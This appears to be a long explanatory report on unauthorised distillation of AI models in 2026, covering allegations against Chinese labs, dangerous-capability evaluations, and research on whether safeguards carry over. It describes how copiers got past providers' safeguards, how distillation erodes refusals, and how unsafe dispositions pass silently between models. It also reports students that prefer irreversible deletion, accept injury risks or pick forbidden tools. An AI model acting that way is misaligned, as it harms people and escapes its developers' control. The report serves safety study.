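# Copied AI models: testing, monitoring and liability when safeguards do not carry over

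## Copied models and the question they raise

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. A company can also distill a rival's model, and American AI companies and officials have spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of doing so on an enormous scale. A copied model, or copy, is one trained in substantial part on the outputs of another company's model, without access to that model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). The model that supplied the outputs is the source model.

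Copied AI models raise a safety problem, though most of the public argument about them concerns trade and theft. A leading AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release and builds protections around them. A competitor who collects a model's answers and uses them to train its own model gains some of the original's abilities, but the copy may lack both the testing and the protections. What should the maker of the copy have to show before releasing it, and who should monitor the harm it causes and pay for the damage?

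### How distillation works

A developer writes or gathers a large set of prompts, sends them to the source model, saves the answers and throws out the poor ones. Each remaining pair of prompt and answer becomes a training example. Training then adjusts the second model's weights, θ, to make the saved answers more probable. In the simplest version it minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the source model's answer to it, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the second model gives to that answer. After enough examples the copy produces similar answers to prompts that nobody ever put to the source. Researchers call the source the "teacher" and the copy the "student".

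Distillation can use a small amount of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an existing Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. However, distillation does not reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires computing power.

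Copiers can use more than a model's answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in its statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of a DeepSeek model. Copiers also value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

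It matters who owns the source model and whether the owner agreed. Most ordinary distillation happens inside one company. Frontier labs routinely distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges, to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions. The company then has the large model's test results, knows how it made the small one, and can run both behind the same filters. The small model is not a copy in the sense above, because it was not trained on the outputs of another company's model.

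In licensed distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model with the owner's permission. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 on terms that explicitly allow this. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict it unless Anthropic consents, AsiaOne reported. A licensee could ask for the original model's safety evidence as part of the deal. A company that copies a rival's model without permission has only the answers it collected and whatever the rival has published.

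### Safeguards and dangerous-capability evaluations

AI companies protect their models with two layers of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are behaviors trained into the model itself. For example, developers reward the model for refusing requests for help with a nerve agent until it usually refuses them. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the company's servers, and include filters on prompts and answers, checks on account holders, and monitoring for misuse.

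A system-level safeguard can redirect a request instead of refusing it. When a filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 model flagged a request about cyberattacks or biology, the system passed it to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quoted in June. Such filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic expected its September update to reduce interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

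Of the two layers, a copy could inherit only the refusals. In the formula above, the source model contributes only its answers, the yᵢ. If the source refuses a request and the copier keeps that refusal as a training example, the copy may learn to refuse too. A filter is a separate program on servers the copier doesn't control, and it isn't contained in the answers, so the copier has to build one or go without. If the copier publishes the weights, which makes the copy an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it without a filter.

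System-level safeguards can still affect a copy indirectly, by withholding certain answers from the copier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how Zhipu, a Chinese lab that trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

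A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers might have the model try to break into a mock computer network, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without its help. They are trying to measure the model's ability, which is separate from its disposition, meaning what it tends to do among the things it can do. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero on a naive test, even though it may know the answers. Testers therefore put much of their work into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. They rephrase tasks, supply tools, allow repeated attempts and, if they have the access, test a version that has had no refusal training.

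Developers generally use evaluation results to decide how strong a model's safeguards have to be, so a high score does not necessarily stop a release. Without an evaluation, even a company that intends to add its own safeguards does not know what they must prevent.

### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI had complained of unauthorised distillation since early 2025, but most of the published figures come from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The labs had focused on coding, the use of software tools, and the reasoning a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts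 between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report covered seven labs and gave counts for all except SenseTime and MiniMax.

| Company | Anthropic's report | Period observed | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February 2026 | not given | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | not given | over 3.4 million |
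| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not given | over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

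These counts are a poor measure of how much any model's training relied on Claude. They cover different periods, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures do not measure how far Chinese AI as a whole relies on distillation. An exchange also does not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's traffic over ten days in June was used to clean up outputs it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

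In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and US officials alleged that the company had covertly distilled Fable 5 and other models for its new Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

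Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with model release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies also state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, writing in the same month, said the campaigns it had traced targeted its Opus models, and the attempt on Fable it described was made by Zhipu and failed. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers some other way, but there is little public evidence about that particular case.

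Later disclosures have broadened the account of distillation more than they have confirmed it. In October, Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. The Reuters investigation in November found that distillation of American models had spread in China from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. AsiaOne reported that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

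### The replies

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. TechInformed found no public response from the three labs that Anthropic named in February. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied in July in a personal post quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The timing is some evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but weaker evidence against the claim that it used some of them. Fable 5 had first reached users by 11 June, when Willison quoted Anthropic's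 apology for how it had launched the model, and developers can add distilled examples to an otherwise finished model, as the Shanghai researchers did.

Beijing rejected the September advisory outright. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Chinese regulators were a little softer in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual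 property, but made no concrete commitment.

Anthropic and the three US agencies all accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and AsiaOne states that it is not illegal. Several AI experts quoted by Shen argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so taking it cannot be intellectual-property theft. Other critics pointed out in Newswav's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI* that many AI systems themselves learned from material whose creators may never have been properly paid.

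These points about fairness and property are serious, but they don't change the safety problem. A copy that can help design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its maker paid for the training data or took it. The disagreement over how much distillation contributed does matter for safety, because a model trained on a few thousand of a rival's answers is hardly a copy of it. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the American lead. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was only one factor, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

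### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic's safety argument rests on its February claim that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American developers build against weapons work and cyberattacks. By September the company was saying without qualification that the safeguards "do not transfer". It also reported that, in its own research, a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. It published no data with that finding. Anthropic also competes commercially with the copies and supports export controls against the countries where their makers work, so others need to test its claim.

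The claim that safeguards do not carry over to a copied model is true almost by definition for system-level safeguards, since the filters stay on the source company's servers. Experiments on what a copy inherits can test whether the claim also holds for model-level safeguards. A copy that inherits no protection may still have some, because its maker can train it to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it.

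Drug regulators have dealt with copies for decades. The maker of a generic drug can rely on the clinical trials that the original company paid for, instead of repeating them, if it shows that its product delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. The law also determines who must report side effects and who pays if the drug injures someone. Might the developer of a copied model likewise rely on the source model's safety evidence?

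## What a copy takes from its source

Safety evidence about a source model applies to a copy only as far as the copy resembles the source. System-level safeguards do not carry over, because they stay on the source company's servers. Abilities, refusals and dispositions may carry over, because they all affect the source's output, which the copy learns from. Researchers have tested all three in controlled experiments, nearly always on small open-weight models.

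### Ability and style

Early imitation models gained less ability than people thought. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, mostly because the models had picked up its style, including its lists and confident tone. On a test of factual knowledge, the training lowered the largest model's score from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Narrow copying worked much better. The same model scored 27% when trained instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to those in the test.

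Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that a modest amount of later training mainly teaches it to draw on the knowledge it already has.

Later experiments produced clearer gains. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on correct worked answers from the larger Qwen3-32B to questions in science, engineering and mathematics (7B and 32B are the models' sizes in billions of weights). On unseen questions from the same subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the smaller model's score rose from 36.5% to 54.8%. It rose almost as much, from 38.5% to 55.3%, in eight subjects that the training questions did not cover. On a harder graduate-level science test, its score hardly changed. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B started at 60.2% on the unseen science questions and gained only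 two points.

The gain in uncovered subjects shows that ability can spread beyond what the copier asked about. This lends some support to Anthropic's unpublished finding that a copy can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either. But answering exam questions is very different from helping someone work with pathogens, and none of the experiments described here measured dangerous capabilities. If Gudibande and colleagues are right about pre-training, some of a copy's dangerous knowledge would come from its own pre-training rather than from the source.

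### Teaching refusals on purpose

The imitation models of 2023 picked up some of ChatGPT's safety behavior. The more ChatGPT data they trained on, the less toxic their output became, and they learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. Their training data were ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT had sometimes refused requests. A company that collects answers about coding and the use of software tools will get few refusals and has little reason to keep them, since a model learns nothing about code from them.

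Deliberately training a copy on its source's refusals may not make it safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They put about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small models on its answers. They then tested the three models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. After the training, the share of these prompts that got harmful answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama difference could be chance. The share for o1-mini itself was 3.1%.

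Zhang and colleagues partly blame the kind of answer o1-mini gives. By their rough count, only 57% of its answers were simple refusals. Another third were borderline answers that discussed a sensitive subject carefully, for example by giving its history or steering an unsafe role-play in a harmless direction. Earlier research found that training on such material can weaken a model's refusals. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline answers, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed. They also suspect forgetting, since the students' scores on school mathematics fell by 4 to 8 points.

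A student model might learn safety better from a teacher's reasoning than from a bare refusal. In deliberative alignment, a teacher model receives a written safety policy along with each request, reasons about whether the request breaks the policy, and then answers. The student trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students. The students learned to reason in this way, but a larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also greatly reduced their students' general ability. One student with 14 billion weights lost about half of its score on ordinary tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

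The students' remaining failures were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request and found many cases where the student had failed on a single try but answered safely more than half the time. The unsafe answers also looked more like those of the student's base model, the version that had not yet been taught. When the researchers chose from each set of eight the answer whose internal representation least resembled the base model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. The teaching had therefore added safe behavior without removing the unsafe behavior of the base model, which the source's developer has never tested.

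Refusals transfer far better when the student has access to more than the teacher's text. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) broke the safety training of three models by mixing harmful examples into data that taught them to write database queries. They then repaired each model by distilling from its original, undamaged version. In the best case, where the repair used the same prompt format as the attack, harmful answers fell from 62.1% to 2.4% in Llama-2-7B and from 61.6% to 7.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, and both models could still write the queries. This shows that distillation can carry refusals. But these students had started from the same weights as their teachers, and the method needs the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. A company that copies a rival's model from saved answers has neither the shared starting weights nor those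 probabilities.

### Losing refusals the student already had

A copier usually starts from a model that already refuses some harmful requests, so the copy could in principle keep that model's protections even if it inherits none from the source. But distillation can weaken those protections, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models from larger ones in the same family, using a standard set of harmless instructions. After distillation, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 39.8% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, up from 12.2%. Gemma-2-2B's compliance rose from 16.0% to 51.4% on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

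The students' refusals seem to have weakened because distillation is further training, rather than because the teacher's safety failed to transfer. Further training of any kind tends to wear down refusals. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the same students on the same instructions and reference answers without a teacher. Gemma then complied with 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation. Their Qwen student showed the same pattern on HarmBench. The teacher made HarmBench results much worse only in the Llama student.

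The format of the training examples mattered a great deal. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When Budathoki and colleagues removed these markers during training, Gemma's figure rose only to 19.2%, though the student also improved less at following instructions. They found a matching difference in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, which separate harmful from harmless prompts along a particular direction. On a scale where 1 means no change, the cosine similarity between Gemma's direction and the original was 0.53 after training in the chat format and 0.99 after training on plain text.

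Training a copy on plain text is a less reliable fix once a user changes the prompt format. Without the chat markers, the Gemma student trained this way complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, against 19.9% for the undistilled model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight copy can leave the markers out.

### Subliminal learning

A disposition can pass from one model to another through training data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output containing anything else. A student model trained only on the remaining numbers then named cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

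One proposed explanation is that a model's probabilities for unrelated tokens are entangled, so training that makes certain numbers more likely also makes the word "cat" more likely. A student with different weights would have different entanglements. This would fit the original result, since *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports that the effect appeared there mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

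Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained students with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect depended heavily on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The researchers could not check the strongest of the original results, which used OpenAI's training service, because OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

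A fondness for wolves is harmless, but weakened refusals can travel the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's damage reaches its student. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by degrees and had each weakened version answer harmless prompts. They trained the original, undamaged model on those answers, then put 100 harmful requests to teacher and student. Their transfer ratio is

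τ = (S − S₀) / (T − T₀),

where T and S are the shares of harmful requests that the weakened teacher and its student answered, T₀ is the share for the teacher before anyone weakened it, and S₀ is the share for a student of that unweakened teacher. A ratio of 0 means that none of the damage passed on, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Model | Weakened teacher (T) | Its student (S) | Transfer ratio (τ) |
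|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen students got steadily worse from a much earlier point. The individual figures are rough because they are based on 100 requests, and 19% of the teacher's outputs were garbled at the last Llama step. Still, the difference between the two models is large, and nobody could have predicted it by reading the training data.

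These tests used the same model as teacher and student, which is least like copying a rival's model. Dang and colleagues also tried a student from another model family. They trained a Llama teacher to prefer deleting things, for example closing an account it could have suspended. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe". They gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks where deletion was possible but not required.

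The biased Llama student deleted first on 35.5% of the test cases, against 1.2% for the original model. Part of that increase came from the training format, since a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions deleted first on 6.9%. When Dang and colleagues let the models investigate before acting and carried out their commands, 33.9% of the biased student's runs ended with something destroyed, against 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model. They also had a second AI model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion, and it found almost nothing left to remove.

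The result was weaker for Qwen students of the Llama teacher. They deleted first on an average of 25.5% of tasks, up from 16.2% before training, but the three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%. Because the runs varied so much, the average is weak evidence that the habit crossed from one model family to the other.

### Imprinting

Tang and Yen's experiment is closer to real copying, because the teachers answered useful questions correctly and the students were different models from their teachers. The experiment began with 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injuring someone, and the model either delays the change until the risk is gone or decides that 2% is low enough to go ahead. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B towards the cautious endings and another towards the less cautious ones.

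The result was checked on ManagerBench, a benchmark in which a model runs an operation and must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option in 56.3% of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%, and the unmodified model in 50.6%. Yet the three did not differ significantly in their exam scores or their willingness to answer harmful requests.

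The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer per question from each teacher. This gave them matching training sets with no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three students on each set: Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the teacher's developer; Mistral's Ministral-8B; and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. They repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

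The table shows how often each student avoided harm on ManagerBench.

| Teacher made from | Student | Before distillation | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
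| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |

With the Qwen teachers, every student moved in its teacher's direction. Tang and Yen retrained two of the students twice more from different random starting points, and the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions stayed between 17 and 28 points. In one scenario, a delivery company's AI can halve delivery times, but with a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The one with the harm-accepting teacher chose speed, noting that leading companies already ran that risk, and the other chose safety.

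The Mistral teachers had less effect. The gap was 13.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 points in Ministral and almost nothing in Granite, and Tang and Yen did not find out why. The weaker effect is a reason not to assume that imprinting always occurs in distillation. The harm-avoiding students also became more reluctant to accept damage to property when no person was at risk, so they may have learned general caution more than concern for people.

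The students did not rank consistently by teacher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A developer who ran only these tests would have found little to distinguish students that made quite different decisions about risking people's safety. When a forbidden software tool had an openly harmful name, the harm-accepting teacher's students also picked it more often in the two models tested. The results were less clear when the same tool had an innocent name.

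Tang and Yen also looked for what in the teachers' answers carries the disposition. They gave both teachers the same partial answers and compared the next token each would write. The tokens differed at about 2% of positions, mostly on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap by 64% in Granite and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions. Having a different model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the gap.

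In another variant, two of the students wrote their own answers, and the teacher only scored them by the probability it assigned to each token. The disposition still passed to the students, with smaller gaps of 7 and 9 points. This suggests that a teacher can influence a student even when the training data contain none of the teacher's text. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a grader, but rubric grades contain much less information than token probabilities, so the result doesn't show that Claude's dispositions reached a DeepSeek model that way.

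### What later safety training repaired

A developer can train a copy again after distillation to make it safer. Tang and Yen tried this on students of the harm-accepting and the unmodified Qwen teachers, and the results depended heavily on the method. Training the students to imitate safety-related answers backfired. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all of them, and they complied with 60% or more of HarmBench's harmful requests.

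Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and rewards the better one, worked much better. It cut the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student's compliance with HarmBench requests from 20.5% to 4.0% and raised its harm avoidance from 31.0% to 39.3%. But it also raised the harm avoidance of the unmodified teacher's student from 45.6% to 52.1%, so the gap between the two students only narrowed from about 15 points to 13. In Granite the gap narrowed from 17 points to 7, and both students ended up far more cautious than Granite had been before any distillation.

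Later training restored refusals well but removed only part of the difference in disposition. Researchers had deliberately given these models a bad teacher, and for Granite at least, the remaining difference hardly matters in practice. The larger worry is that a developer will see the refusal score improve and assume that the rest has improved too.

### Does capability transfer while safety stays behind?

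Anthropic's position, roughly that capability transfers and safety does not, holds for filters but not always for dispositions, as the column for unmodified teachers in the table above shows. Nobody had trained the ordinary Qwen3-32B to be especially cautious, and its answers contained nothing about safety, yet all three students avoided harm more often after learning from it, by 10 to 21 points. They took on some of its caution along with its skill at exam questions. The unmodified Mistral teacher produced mixed results, and Qwen2.5-7B became less cautious after learning from it.

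Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a copier who collects refusals may still end up with a model that refuses less. But data without refusals does not necessarily make the copy refuse less. After learning from the unmodified Qwen3-32B, Ministral's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests fell from 68.0% to 57.7% and Granite's from 32.7% to 24.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 34.1% to 48.9% after training on the same answers.

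How much ability a student model gains from its source depends on what the student already knows and on how closely the training questions match those on the test.

It would be more accurate to say that a copy's safety is unpredictable. Anthropic's milder wording from February, that copies are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, is defensible for refusals, because further training easily erodes them and a copier has little reason to collect them. Its September claim that safeguards "do not transfer" goes beyond the published evidence on trained behavior. The practical worry remains, because two students of the same teacher, trained on the same harmless answers, had refusal rates that moved in opposite directions. The teacher's test results and the training data would not have shown which rate would rise and which would fall.

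### How far small experiments reach

The students in these experiments had between half a billion and 32 billion weights. The limited evidence on size suggests that transfer is weaker in larger students but still occurs. Dang and colleagues found that a 32-billion-weight student deleted first on 22.8% of tasks, up from 6.6% before training, but that student had the same base model as its teacher.

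The training method may matter more than the size. Every student that picked up a disposition from Tang and Yen's answers, Dang and colleagues' plans or König and colleagues' harmless prompts was trained with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappears when training can change every weight, as commercial training may well do. They tested animal preferences passed through lists of numbers, so their result may not apply to worked answers in natural language. Nobody has yet repeated the imprinting experiment with full training, so its relevance to commercial copies is uncertain.

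The teachers were artificial too. A company that copied Claude or GPT would be learning from a model whose developer had worked hard on its safety, not from one that researchers had trained to accept injuries. If dispositions pass to large copies at all, copies of Claude or GPT may have inherited some caution. Teachers also differ without researchers' tampering. The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of ManagerBench cases and the unmodified Mistral model in 36.8%, so a copier's choice of source could affect how often the copy avoids harm, even if nobody intended it.

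A commercial copy also goes through much more than one round of distillation. Tang and Yen used about 16,000 questions, while the campaigns Anthropic alleges involved tens of millions of exchanges. A developer would then mix whatever it kept with its own data and safety training. Official tests of the alleged copies examine the finished product, but they can't separate the source's influence from what the developer added or neglected.

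## What official tests of alleged copies found

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have published most of the official tests of the models that American officials call copies. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Both have concentrated on hacking ability. They tested the models as new releases rather than as copies, and their reports on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 do not discuss distillation.

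### Kimi K3

K3 is the most useful case because the NSA, CISA and FBI name Claude Fable 5, a leading American model, as one of its sources, and because UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 real security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write code that exploits it as fully as possible, and it earns credit for each of 16 levels it reaches. The most serious level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

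The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. K3 made ten attempts.

The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models (average) |
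|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws where the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers had deliberately left.

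A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, as TechInformed pointed out. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The 32 steps also vary in difficulty, so the averages of 17 and 28.5 steps show which model is more capable, but not how many times more capable.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of task.

### General ability and hacking ability

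On general benchmarks, K3 looked much closer to the American leaders. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, reports that K3 beat Fable 5 by 91.2 to 88.0 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and lost by 58.7 to 60.2 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* judged that Moonshot's results put K3 among the strongest systems but did not show that it had passed the best American ones. Someone who saw only these scores might have expected K3 to be nearly as good at hacking as the American leaders.

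The size of the mismatch depends on which American models K3 is compared with. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the institutes did not name the models behind the 76.2% average. In a separate run of ExploitBench, reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, not far above K3's 32.2%. The two runs are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other. But Moonshot's table puts K3 ahead of both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp and SciCode, so K3 still did worse at exploits than its general scores suggest.

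The GLM-5.2 assessment allows a cleaner comparison because CAISI ran both the general tests and the hacking tests itself. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
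| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
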